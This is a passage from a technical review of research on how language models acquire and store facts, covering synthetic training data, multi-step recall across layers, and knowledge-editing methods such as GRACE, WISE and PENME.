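Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to inconsistent representations. They trained a linear classifier to predict a person's job from the model's hidden states on questions, then tested it on hidden states from biographies. In both cases they used the state at the point where the model was about to predict the job, just before a feed-forward layer. The classifier's accuracy differed greatly between questions and full biographies after two-stage training, but much less after mixed training. When they reduced the biography to the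 single sentence about the job, the gap fell below 10 percentage points in both models. They conclude that the main problem is the length of the text before the attribute or the attribute's position in that text, and that the change from statement to question matters less.

This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that the earlier sentences become part of the cue for the fact. But a small gap alone doesn't show that the states contain the fact, because the classifier could do equally poorly on both. The measurements also come from the end of the prompt, so they don't show what the model computes at the name.

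*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compares continued training on one biography per person with training on about five. Models trained on more versions attended more to the person's name relative to the words expressing the relation. The paper proposes that a phrase the model has seen with many different answers does little to predict any one of them, so training shifts attention towards the tokens that narrow the answer down. However, both pathways need information from the name, so greater attention to it doesn't show which one the model uses.

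### More wordings or more content?

Experiments with real documents are harder to interpret because rewriting a text often changes more than its wording. The new version may state relations that the original left implicit, resemble the test questions more closely, or contain more tokens.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the main entities in each document and then write about how each pair or group of three is related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens. After training on them, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.22% of four-choice questions about the documents without seeing the text, up from 39.49% before training. Training on the original documents instead lowered its score.

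Rephrasing the documents worked less well. The researchers stopped at 38 million tokens, where the rephrased text was already clearly behind EntiGraph and improving more slowly, so EntiGraph's advantage doesn't come only from having more tokens. EntiGraph can also connect facts that the documents state separately. Suppose one sentence places Slovenia in Antarctica and another gives Mount Vinson as Antarctica's highest mountain. A text about Slovenia and Mount Vinson can connect them directly, so the model can learn the connection without combining the two facts itself.

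Yang, Band and colleagues build this idea into a simplified mathematical model. It treats a document as a set of directed links between entities and assumes that a language model learns only the links it sees in training. At each step, EntiGraph picks two entities and, if a chain of links leads from the first to the second, adds a direct link from the first to every other entity in the chain. Accuracy stops rising once every pair connected by a chain has a direct link. EntiGraph's gains can therefore come from writing out the consequences of the original facts, even if those facts are no better attached to their entities. Some training objectives for inserted facts also write out consequences.

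Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of text more closely in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. In Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study a document, such as linking its facts to related ones, drawing analogies or testing itself, and then writes training text for each. In the task-specific version, the model is also told what kind of test to expect. The researchers generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. SimpleWikiQA contains 3,449 questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, and the FinanceBench questions below ask for information from company filings.

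| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3% | 61.5% |

The amount of generated text was held fixed, so it doesn't explain these differences. Whether the text contained the answers doesn't explain them either. The researchers checked 100 SimpleWikiQA questions and found that all the methods soon produced text containing most of the answers. The question-and-answer text contained slightly more of them than the Active Reading text but led to lower scores.

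Lin and colleagues think diversity is the reason. They measured how many word sequences the synthetic texts about a document shared, and found less repetition with Active Reading than with the other methods. But paraphrases and question-answer pairs were both highly repetitive, and training on them gave very different SimpleWikiQA scores, 25.7% and 47.9%. The question-answer pairs probably did better because they resembled the test and, as in mixed training, made the model recall a fact from a short prompt. This advantage disappeared on FinanceBench. Less repetitive text can also contain new content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of varied wording.

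When the researchers expanded the set of Wikipedia articles fourfold and then sixteenfold, accuracy on the original questions instead fell substantially. Raising the learning rate and mixing in a large share of ordinary pretraining text later restored it. In one of the weaker runs, the model was asked who won an award in 2010 and named the winner from a different year, so it had retrieved something connected with the award but not the correct fact.

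Later work supports the distinction between wording and content. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of tokens fixed and replaced some paraphrases with "auxiliary views", which reformulate the ideas in a document. This improved recall even of near-verbatim sentences from the original, whereas paraphrasing helped only at smaller batch sizes. *SPA* (2026) reports that a small, fixed set of prompts for generating such text matches or outperforms more complex methods on three benchmarks.

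Varying the training text without adding new content can also help. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) replaces random input tokens during training but still requires the model to predict the original next token. This reduces the need for paraphrases with almost no overhead. It adds no relations or documents, so the benefit probably comes from making the model less dependent on the exact preceding text. But the method can also replace tokens in the entity's name, so it doesn't specifically favour storing the fact there.

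The biography experiments are still better evidence of where facts are stored than the larger experiments, because they vary the wording and order of the same six facts and examine hidden states. EntiGraph and Active Reading show that varied text improves answers in ordinary pretrained models, but we can't tell from their scores whether the improvement comes from the name, the wording of the question or a newly stated relation. Llama had also probably already learned many of the Wikipedia facts in pretraining, so Active Reading may partly strengthen facts that were weakly stored.

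### When question training weakens the name

Even if varied text attaches a fact to a name, later training can teach the model to ignore it. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how this can happen when developers fine-tune a model on correct answers about obscure entities.

The answer to "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" is "actor", which is a reasonable guess from the word "occupation" alone. A model that has learned little about Wallock can improve its training score more by relying on "occupation" than by attending to his name.

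Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a transformer with a single attention layer. The prompt consists of a subject token $s$ and a question token $p$ that indicates the relation, and the correct answer is $a$. Each token has a fixed vector $\phi$, and $W_V$ determines what attention reads from it. If $f$ is the model's current prediction, the usefulness of each token is

$$u_s = (\phi(a) - f)^T W_V\,\phi(s), \qquad u_p = (\phi(a) - f)^T W_V\,\phi(p)$$

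A training step then changes the matrix that controls attention in proportion to

$$(u_s - u_p)\,\big(\phi(s) - \phi(p)\big)\,\phi(p)^T$$

Attention shifts to the subject or the question token, whichever is more useful. Because the question token appears in every question about the relation, the shift affects all subjects, including well-known ones. After a moderate loss of attention to the subject, the model still recalls strongly stored facts but replaces weaker ones with a generic answer. The weaker facts are not erased, since $W_V$ can stay the same throughout.

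To test this in full-size models, the researchers fine-tuned on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set used popular entities and the other used obscure ones. The test questions covered the same three relations but had other answers, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the answers from training. Models trained on popular entities scored 44.5%, and those trained on obscure entities scored 37.4%. The gap was largest for the less popular test entities, as the theory predicts. In Llama-7B, training on obscure entities also led to less attention to the subject's tokens.

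A wrong answer after question training can therefore have at least two causes. In the single-biography models, the probes couldn't find the attribute from the name. In Ghosal and colleagues' account, the information is still available from the subject, but the model attends to it too little. More varied text about the entity should help with the first problem, and may help with the second by strengthening the memory. Choosing better-known entities for the questions addresses the second directly. Training on a random half of the questions worked almost as well as training on the most popular half, so a training set doesn't have to exclude all obscure facts.

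### The limits of a fact attached to a name

*Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* studies what a model can do with facts it has learned well. Every biography in the original data begins with the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on reverse questions, which give some or all of a person's attributes and ask for the name. They trained on questions about half of the people and tested on the other half.

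Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Rewording, shuffling, repeating the full name and mixed training made no real difference. Accuracy improved only when the pretraining text put some attributes before the first mention of the name, for example by giving the name only at the end of the biography. This is another case of the reversal curse. Varied text can attach Anya's employer to her name, but it doesn't attach her name to the employer unless some of the text mentions the employer first.

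A model can also fail forward questions when it has to use a fact rather than just recall it. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could recall nearly every birth date and fine-tuned it to say whether people were born in an even-numbered month. After training on 10,000 people, it answered 75.9% of questions about others correctly, when guessing would give 50%. If it wrote down the month first, it scored 94.2%. They also assigned each field of study an arbitrary rank and asked which of two people had the higher-ranked field. Without writing the fields down, the model did barely better than chance after training on 50,000 people, but it scored 99.6% when it wrote them down.

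The model in these tests was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. This was the version in which the probes could read nearly every attribute before the text stated it. Both probes read only the final layer, so their results don't show whether the attribute was available early enough for the model to use it in another step.

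## Can a fact sit in the entity's representation at the wrong depth?

Allen-Zhu and Li could read nearly every attribute of a person from the model's final layer with probes. Answering a two-step question also depends on which layer supplies the attribute, because a transformer runs each layer once, from the bottom up, and a layer can use only the output of the layers below it.

Suppose an edit changes Slovenia's continent to Antarctica, and the model is then given the prompt "The highest mountain on the continent that Slovenia belongs to is". Suppose also that layers 3 to 8 of this 32-layer model store Antarctica's mountains. When a prompt contains the word "Antarctica", these layers add Mount Vinson to the vector at that word's position. This prompt doesn't contain the word, so the model has to compute the continent first. If Antarctica appears in the residual stream only at layer 10, layers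 3 to 8 have already run and can't use it. The model can then answer only if some layer after 10 also stores the mountain.

A new fact can therefore fail at either step. If it is needed for the first step, it may enter the residual stream too late for the second lookup. If it is needed for the second, it may be stored in layers that run before the model has identified the bridge entity. ROME's early-layer edits to GPT-J could have the second problem, which would explain the low scores that He and colleagues report on bridge questions.

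### Where the bridge entity appears

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument. They built 82,020 two-step queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six Llama and Pythia models. For each model, they removed the queries it could answer with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", because it could get those right without taking both steps.

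To find out when each entity appears, they used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt designed to make the model name and describe what the state represents. For queries that Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model, answered correctly, the bridge entity (John Lennon in the example) first appeared at the last token of the source entity ("Imagine") at layer 8.9 on average. The answer first appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 13.5 on average. When the model knew both facts but failed the combined query, these averages were 11.9 and 17.2. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failed queries than in successful ones.

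Biran and colleagues then tested whether extra layers would help, using a technique they call back-patching. They copied a token's hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and let the model continue from there. The patch adds no outside information, but the state passes through some layers a second time, including early ones that may store the second fact. At least one patch produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token.

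These percentages are upper limits because a query counted as recovered if any pairing of a later layer with an earlier one worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairings. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't practical unless someone can choose the layers in advance. The results still suggest that many failures don't come from missing knowledge.

The order is less strict in longer questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with two to four steps in *Layer-Order Inversion*. When Llama 3 8B answered four-step questions correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. Such an early answer may be a guess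 based on associated words. They found no such reversal in two-step questions, so the layer-order argument still holds for the cases most editing benchmarks test.

### Facts that the upper layers never learn

It is hard to know how a pretrained model's training text presented each fact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included two-step questions that used about 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only as single facts. They then tested the model on new two-step questions, using each kind of fact as the first step and as the second.

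| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-step training | Used in two-step training | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only singly | Used in two-step training | Over 80% | 97% |
| Used in two-step training | Seen only singly | Near 0% | 97% |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near 0% | 84% |

The standard model could use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first step of a two-step question, but almost never as the second. It identified the bridge entity by layer 5, which left the second lookup to layers 6 to 8. For a single-fact question, the lower layers find the object by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map could reproduce this conversion almost exactly, though it worked much less well for two-step questions. Training on a single fact therefore puts little pressure on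 the upper layers to store the fact itself.

They tested this explanation by training the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. Two-step accuracy improved substantially, although the extra training contained no two-step questions. The looped model in the table instead solves the problem by running the same four layers twice, so the second pass can retrieve any fact that the first pass could.

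Looping isn't always enough. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "depth-local storage" for facts that are available in some layers but missing from those where the second lookup happens. They trained models on two separate sets of 500 invented entities and used only one set in two-step training. A looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-step questions about that set but only 8.3% of those about the other. Without looping, the scores were below 20% for the first set and about zero for the second. This is a harder test than holding out 5% of the facts, because the model never practises combining any fact from the second set.

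After the first pass, the looped model assigned the correct bridge entity a probability of nearly 100%, so the entity was available in time. But the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the entity's token embedding, the vector that represents its name before any layer acts on it. The model had learned single facts starting from these embeddings. When Fu and colleagues mixed the embedding into the state between the two passes, in roughly equal parts and without further training, accuracy approached 100% on both sets. A bridge entity therefore has to appear early enough and in a form that the next lookup can use. Their DiscoLoop architecture builds in this mixing.

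These small models learned each fact in very few forms, so their storage probably depends more on depth than a large pretrained model's does. Hochman and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen usually have more than one set of layers that can retrieve a familiar fact. A pretrained model may not have more than one for a fact it has just learned. Some remedies for pretrained models use the same idea as looping. For example, the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a "back-attention" mechanism that lets lower layers use higher-layer information from other tokens, and reports large gains on multi-step questions.

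### Memorised facts that don't combine

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this question for fine-tuning in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They turned facts from two knowledge graphs, one biomedical and one academic, into questions with short answers. Before fine-tuning, six Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights could answer only 3.8–6.0% of such questions.

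In one example, the two training questions are which gene or protein is expressed in embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question is "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" Dai and colleagues call combining the two facts in this way chaining. Both facts are new to the model, whereas most editing benchmarks combine one new fact with one the model has already learned. The model therefore has to use a new fact in the second step as well as the first.

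The researchers taught each model 1,000 facts at once with LoRA for 50 epochs. The models then answered at least 97% of the training questions correctly, but only 5–18% of the chaining questions. They scored 77–98% on intersection questions, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. An intersection question combines two training questions that have the same answer, so the model doesn't need to use one answer to look up another.

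Chaining accuracy was higher when each training run covered only the facts behind a single question, reaching 30–33% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning raised it to about 60% in the two Qwen models tested but left the two Llama models at about 30%. In the LoRA runs that succeeded, the model needed about five or six more epochs after memorising the facts before it could use them.

To see where the facts were, Dai and colleagues developed self-patching. It works on the head entity, which is the entity the question starts from ("embryo" in the example):

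1. Run the chaining question and record the hidden states at the head entity's tokens after a source layer.
2. Run the same question again and write those states into the same tokens at a target layer.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

Patching from a later layer into an earlier one runs the state through the layers in between again, as in back-patching. Patching from an earlier layer into a later one discards whatever the layers in between added to the name's representation. Unlike causal tracing, self-patching doesn't need a run in which the model answers correctly, so researchers can use it to examine failures directly.

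The table shows chaining accuracy after training on 1,000 facts. "Best patch" is the share of questions that the model answered with at least one pair of layers.

| Model | Biomedical, no patch | Biomedical, best patch | Academic, no patch | Academic, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 44.0% | 4.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4% | 54.2% | 5.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 50.4% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
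| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.2% | 31.6% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.8% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

Dai and colleagues also repeated the scan during training. Before the model had memorised the facts, almost no patch helped. Among runs that eventually succeeded, some patch restored the answer as soon as the model had memorised the facts in 73% of Llama 3.1 8B runs and 63% of Qwen2.5-7B runs. Without a patch, the models were right at that point in only 12% and 5%. In these runs, the range of useful layer pairs then grew until the model needed no patch. In failed runs, the range stopped growing too soon. The researchers think it stops because the training loss is close to zero once the model can recite the facts, which leaves little to drive further changes.

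They conclude that the model stores new facts in layers that its multi-step computation doesn't use. The most effective patches moved states from late or early layers into middle layers. The fact arriving too late could explain why the patches from late layers worked, but not the patches from early layers, because those states were available before the middle layers ran and the ordinary computation still failed. Perhaps the layers in between had overwritten something useful or added a competing answer.

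### How much of the gain comes from searching?

The best patch for each question is chosen from many attempts using the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a full scan covers 784 layer pairs. Its rise from 12.4% to 50.4% doesn't mean that any single pair would give 50.4%.

As a control, Dai and colleagues replaced the head entity's state with that of an entity from an unrelated question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B to 19.4%, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on information about the fact. But the control always used the same layer as source and target, which allowed only 28 attempts per question. Trying all 784 layer combinations might have raised the control above 19.4%, so the difference between 19.4% and 50.4% probably overstates the effect of moving the right state.

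A comparison of token positions is more convincing. It used about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but couldn't combine them. Patching the head entity gave a mean score of 0.64, compared with 0.40 at the end token, 0.20 at the words for either relation and 0.14 at a random position. If each position had the same number of attempts, searching alone can't explain why the entity scored highest. However, the entity patch covers all of the name's tokens, which may make it stronger than a patch at one random token. The score at the end token suggests that the last position also contains information the model could use with more layers, so the failure isn't confined to the name.

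Even with the best patch, about half of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the biomedical questions and 69% of its answers to the academic ones were still wrong. The scan moves states only at the head entity, so it would miss facts the model stores elsewhere. It also can't give the upper layers a second fact they never learned, which caused the failures in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to write out the two steps raised its biomedical score to 39.0% in a single attempt, with no need to choose layers.

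The successful patches also don't show what the state at the name contains. In Dai and colleagues' examples, the relation comes before the entity, as in "expressed in embryo". Attention can bring the relation to "embryo", so the state there may contain the answer to that question rather than a fact tied to the name in any text. States taken from the memorised single-fact question worked with much the same layer pairs (correlation 0.80), but that question contains the same phrase. Taking the state from a neutral sentence about embryos would test whether the fact is stored with the entity.

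### Training the middle layer to match a later one

If useful information about an entity arrives too late, training could try to make it available sooner. Layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), which Dai and colleagues propose, does this by making the head entity's state in a middle layer resemble its state in a later layer. The training loss for a single-fact question is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\|h_i^{\text{mid}} - \operatorname{sg}(h_i^{\text{late}})\|^2}{\|h_i^{\text{late}}\|^2}$$

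Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the answer, $T$ is the set of the head entity's tokens, and $h_i^{\text{mid}}$ and $h_i^{\text{late}}$ are the states of token $i$ at half and three-quarters of the model's depth. The stop-gradient, $\operatorname{sg}$, treats the later state as a fixed target, so training moves the middle state towards it. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the match. Training uses no chaining questions, and the finished model runs without patches.

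| Chaining accuracy, biomedical facts | Fine-tuning | LRSD ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

LRSD improved on plain fine-tuning by 8–9 points for the Qwen models (a relative gain of about 95%) and by 2–3 points for the Llama models (about 20%). It did better in all 12 comparisons (four models with three random seeds each), and the models still recalled about 98% of the single facts. However, all four models still failed more than four-fifths of the chaining questions. The best patches had recovered 32–54% in the same models, so LRSD achieves only a small part of what the search suggested was possible.

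In control runs on Qwen2.5-3B, the choice of both tokens and layers affected the score. Plain fine-tuning scored 10.2%. Matching layer 11 to layer 18 at the entity's tokens raised the score to 15.3%, but applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity gave 10.1%. Matching two late layers gave 11.7%.

In the pilot, pulling layer 18's state back towards layer 11's worked about as well (15.9%) as pulling layer 11's towards layer 18's, so making late information available earlier can't be the whole reason for the gain. LRSD makes the two states almost identical even in chaining questions, so the layers between them hardly change the entity's vector. A more uniform representation across layers may be easier for the second lookup to use, much as a looped model benefits from hidden states that resemble its inputs.

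The same uniformity could damage other knowledge. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), which develops a competing remedy, tested LRSD on edited MQuAKE facts. On 213 questions that led from an edited fact to one the model already knew, LRSD scored 23% in Qwen2.5-7B, 11% in Llama 3 8B and 25% in Qwen3-8B, while plain fine-tuning scored 30% in all three. LRSD also preserved 3–16% of the answers about other subjects with the same relation, compared with 26–42% for plain fine-tuning. Shi trained a separate adapter for each edit and replaced facts the models already knew, so these results don't contradict the gains on new biomedical facts, but they do show that the gains don't carry over to a standard editing benchmark.

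### Too late, or in the wrong form?

Shi proposes instead that the failures occur because fine-tuning writes the new object as a word to output, not as an entity that later layers can look up. For example, if training changes a person's citizenship to Japan, the model may answer "Japan" when asked for the head of state of that person's country. Such answers made up 25–56% of the errors after fine-tuning.

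To find out when the second step needs the bridge entity, Shi recorded the original model's state for an entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and then inserted that state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of [person's name]". In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the state at layers 2 to 10 helped, but inserting it in late layers did not, as expected from the layer-order argument.

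The same replacement, at a single suitable layer, also improved fine-tuned models. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the 213 questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the training method. Writing in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This comparison is fairer than the one with the best patch because it doesn't search all pairs of layers for each question. The gain shows that the edited models could still do the second step once the right entity was in place.

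Fine-tuning did not bring the models' own states at the end of the description closer to the new country at any layer where the second step could use it. AlphaEdit, which writes at the subject's name in early layers, did move these states towards the new entity, and its success on two-step questions depended on how far it moved them.

Dai and colleagues' results suggest that the fact is present at the name but in the wrong layers, while Shi's suggest that fine-tuning never puts the new entity there in a usable form. Both could be true if the state contains the new answer mainly as a word to output, and a second pass through some of the layers converts it into a form the next lookup can use. Writing IGFBP3's neutral state into the middle layers of the embryo question would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model then answered mecasermin, the second fact would be available and the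 problem would be in the bridge. If it still failed, the upper layers may never have learned which drug targets IGFBP3.

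## Can a separate memory keyed by activations generalise without spilling over?

ROME, fine-tuning and most of the remedies for them write new facts into matrices that also store the model's existing knowledge. Another approach leaves those matrices unchanged and stores new facts in a separate memory. For each prompt, a test on the model's activations determines whether the memory or the original layer supplies the output. When the test excludes a prompt, the model answers exactly as it did before the edit. But the test has to pick out every question the fact should answer and no others, so this approach still has to solve the problem of matching keys.

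### How GRACE stores an edit

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model read the edited prompt. The value is a vector that 100 steps of gradient descent have adjusted until the model gives the new answer. For every later prompt, GRACE works as follows:

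1. Take the hidden state entering the layer and find the nearest key by Euclidean distance.
2. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, replace the layer's output with the stored value.
3. Otherwise, run the original layer.

In models that generate text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt. The state there depends on the whole wording of the prompt, so GRACE does not store the new fact at the entity. The vector at "Slovenia" is the same before and after the edit.

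The radii change as edits accumulate. Let $d$ be the distance from a new edit's hidden state to the nearest key, $\epsilon$ that key's radius, and $\epsilon_0$ the starting radius for new entries.

- If $d > \epsilon + \epsilon_0$, GRACE adds a new entry with radius $\epsilon_0$.
- If the new edit is closer than that and has the same answer as the nearest key, GRACE adds no entry and expands the key's radius to $\epsilon + \epsilon_0$.
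- If it is closer but has a different answer, GRACE adds an entry and sets both radii to $d/2$.

The expansion rule compares answers, not entities or relations, so two questions about different people can share an entry if their hidden states are close and their answers match. After 1,000 zsRE edits to a T5 model with 60 million weights, the codebook contained only 137 keys, or about seven edits per key.

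### When no radius works

*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit made on the prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The edit should also apply to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", but not to "The twin city of Portsmouth is", whose wording is closer to the edited prompt.

Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers and that these prompts produce the following ones:

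| Prompt | Hidden state | Distance from the key |
|---|---|---|
| "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" (edited) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| "The twin city of Portsmouth is" | (1, 3) | 2 |
| "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" | (6, 1) | 5 |

The radius has to be above 5 to include the paraphrase and no more than 2 to exclude Portsmouth, so no value works.

GRACE's rules then resolve the conflict in favour of locality. With a starting radius of 6, the edited model answers the paraphrase correctly but also gives Pittsburgh's twin city when asked about Portsmouth. If someone corrects the Portsmouth answer, the new edit is at distance 2 from the existing key and has a different answer, so GRACE sets both radii to 1. The paraphrase is then far outside the first edit's radius. Both radii would also end at 1 if the starting radius were 500.

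Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, made 15 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B with GRACE and found that the radii shrank exponentially when edits conflicted. Starting radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500 all produced poor generalisation and high locality.

Rizwan and colleagues tested how often wording outweighs meaning by comparing CounterFact edits with one paraphrase each and one irrelevant prompt that shared many of the edit's words. In layer 2, the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases in T5-small, 10% in GPT2-XL and 11% in Llama-2-7b. The share was generally higher in the middle layers. These figures aren't GRACE's error rates, because the researchers used averaged token vectors, or a dedicated sentence vector where the model had one, while GRACE takes its key from the last token alone. The conflict may well be worse at that token, judging by the key similarities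 that Liu and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt.

### GRACE by layer and radius

The experiments that introduced GRACE already showed the trade-off. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 sequential zsRE edits to the small T5 model, varying the starting radius and the layer. They split the rewordings of each question into two groups, using one as edits and the other to test the model.

A larger radius improved the answers to unseen rewordings and needed fewer keys, but preserved less of the model's original performance. The layer mattered too. Edits in blocks 2 and 4 generalised well and preserved old knowledge and earlier edits at starting radii of 0.1 and 3.0, whereas edits in block 6 didn't generalise at all and the model also lost many of them. Hartvigsen and colleagues suggest that a layer is easier to edit if it already places questions with the same meaning near one another.

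Their conclusion that GRACE generalises to unseen inputs comes from an easier test than making one edit and trying one paraphrase. Several rewordings of a question could enter the codebook as edits before the model was tested on the held-out ones, so the nearest key might come from a very similar sentence. T5's encoder also processes the question in both directions, so its states may summarise the meaning better. Wang and colleagues think this explains why GRACE does better in T5 than in decoder-only models, where a token's state reflects only the text up to that point.

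### A second copy of the weights

WISE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, stores edits in weights instead of a list of vectors. It copies the second matrix of one late feed-forward layer, usually layer 27 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and trains only the copy on the new facts. The original matrix $W$ stays as it was, and for each prompt a router selects one of the two. With $W'$ for the copy and $k$ for the vector that enters the matrix, the router's score is

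$$s(k) = \|(W' - W)\,k\|$$

The score measures how much the two matrices' outputs differ for the prompt. The model uses the copy if the score exceeds the lowest score that any edit produced during training. WISE therefore has no separate keys. If $W'$ differed from $W$ by a single ROME update, the score would be the absolute value of the whitened similarity between $k$ and the edited key, times a constant.

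Ordinary training wouldn't ensure a large gap between edits and other prompts, so WISE adds a loss for it. With $k_e$ from an edited prompt and $k_i$ from an irrelevant one, the added loss is

$$\max(0,\, s(k_i) - \alpha) + \max(0,\, \beta - s(k_e)) + \max(0,\, \gamma - s(k_e) + s(k_i))$$

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 10$, which pushes irrelevant prompts below 5 and edited ones above 20. They also divide the edits into two groups to limit interference, train each group on its own random 20% of the matrix's entries and then merge the results.

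The researchers compared WISE with GRACE on the same ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B. Locality was 1.00 for both methods throughout, so the table shows only accuracy on the edited questions and their paraphrases.

| Number of edits | GRACE, edited | GRACE, paraphrase | WISE, edited | WISE, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
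| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

WISE's paraphrase accuracy stays close to its accuracy on the edited questions, even after 1,000 edits. As edits accumulate, it mostly loses the facts themselves, not the ability to find them from another wording. GRACE, by contrast, keeps almost every edit but rarely applies one to a paraphrase.

GRACE's lowest scores, 0.08 to 0.16, are harder to explain because the unedited model scored 0.36 on this dataset. A paraphrase outside every radius should get the model's original answer, so the low scores suggest that some paraphrases retrieved the wrong entry, unless the researchers scored the unedited model differently.

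Perfect locality on this test also doesn't show that WISE avoids the conflict between wording and meaning, because the test contains nothing like the Portsmouth prompt. For example, one edited question is about which continent Berkner Island is in, and the matching locality question is about who gets the golden boot if there is a tie, so a router can separate them by topic alone.

Even on this easy test, the router reduced accuracy. Without the added loss, accuracy after 1,000 edits rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on edited questions and from 0.72 to 0.79 on paraphrases, though locality fell from 1.00 to 0.72. In a version of WISE that keeps several memory copies and uses the one with the highest score, the router picked the right copy only about 60% of the time after 3,000 edits. Training each copy to stay inactive on a sample of earlier edits raised this to nearly 88%.

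### Learning a space in which a radius works

If the original hidden states put Portsmouth closer than the paraphrase, a small network can learn to rearrange them. PENME, which Rizwan and colleagues developed, passes the output of an early feed-forward layer through two trained layers before it measures any distance. The training pairs always include an edited prompt. Let $x$ be its projected state and $z$ the projected state of the other prompt. For a paraphrase, the loss is

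$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - z\|^2$$

and for an irrelevant prompt or a different edit, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m - \|x - z\|)^2$$

In the twin-city example, with a margin $m$ of 4, the paraphrase at distance 5 adds 12.5 to the loss and the Portsmouth prompt at distance 2 adds 2. Training reduces both terms by moving the paraphrase closer and pushing the Portsmouth prompt out to a distance of at least 4. If the paraphrase ended up at distance 1, any radius between 1 and 4 would separate the two prompts.

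Training the projection on 1,000 CounterFact edits reduced the share of 500 other edits for which an irrelevant prompt was closer than the paraphrase. That share fell from 46% to 6.4% in T5-small, from 10% to 2.8% in GPT2-XL and from 11% to zero in Llama-2-7b. This is good evidence that the early hidden states contain information about meaning, because they are the projection's only input.

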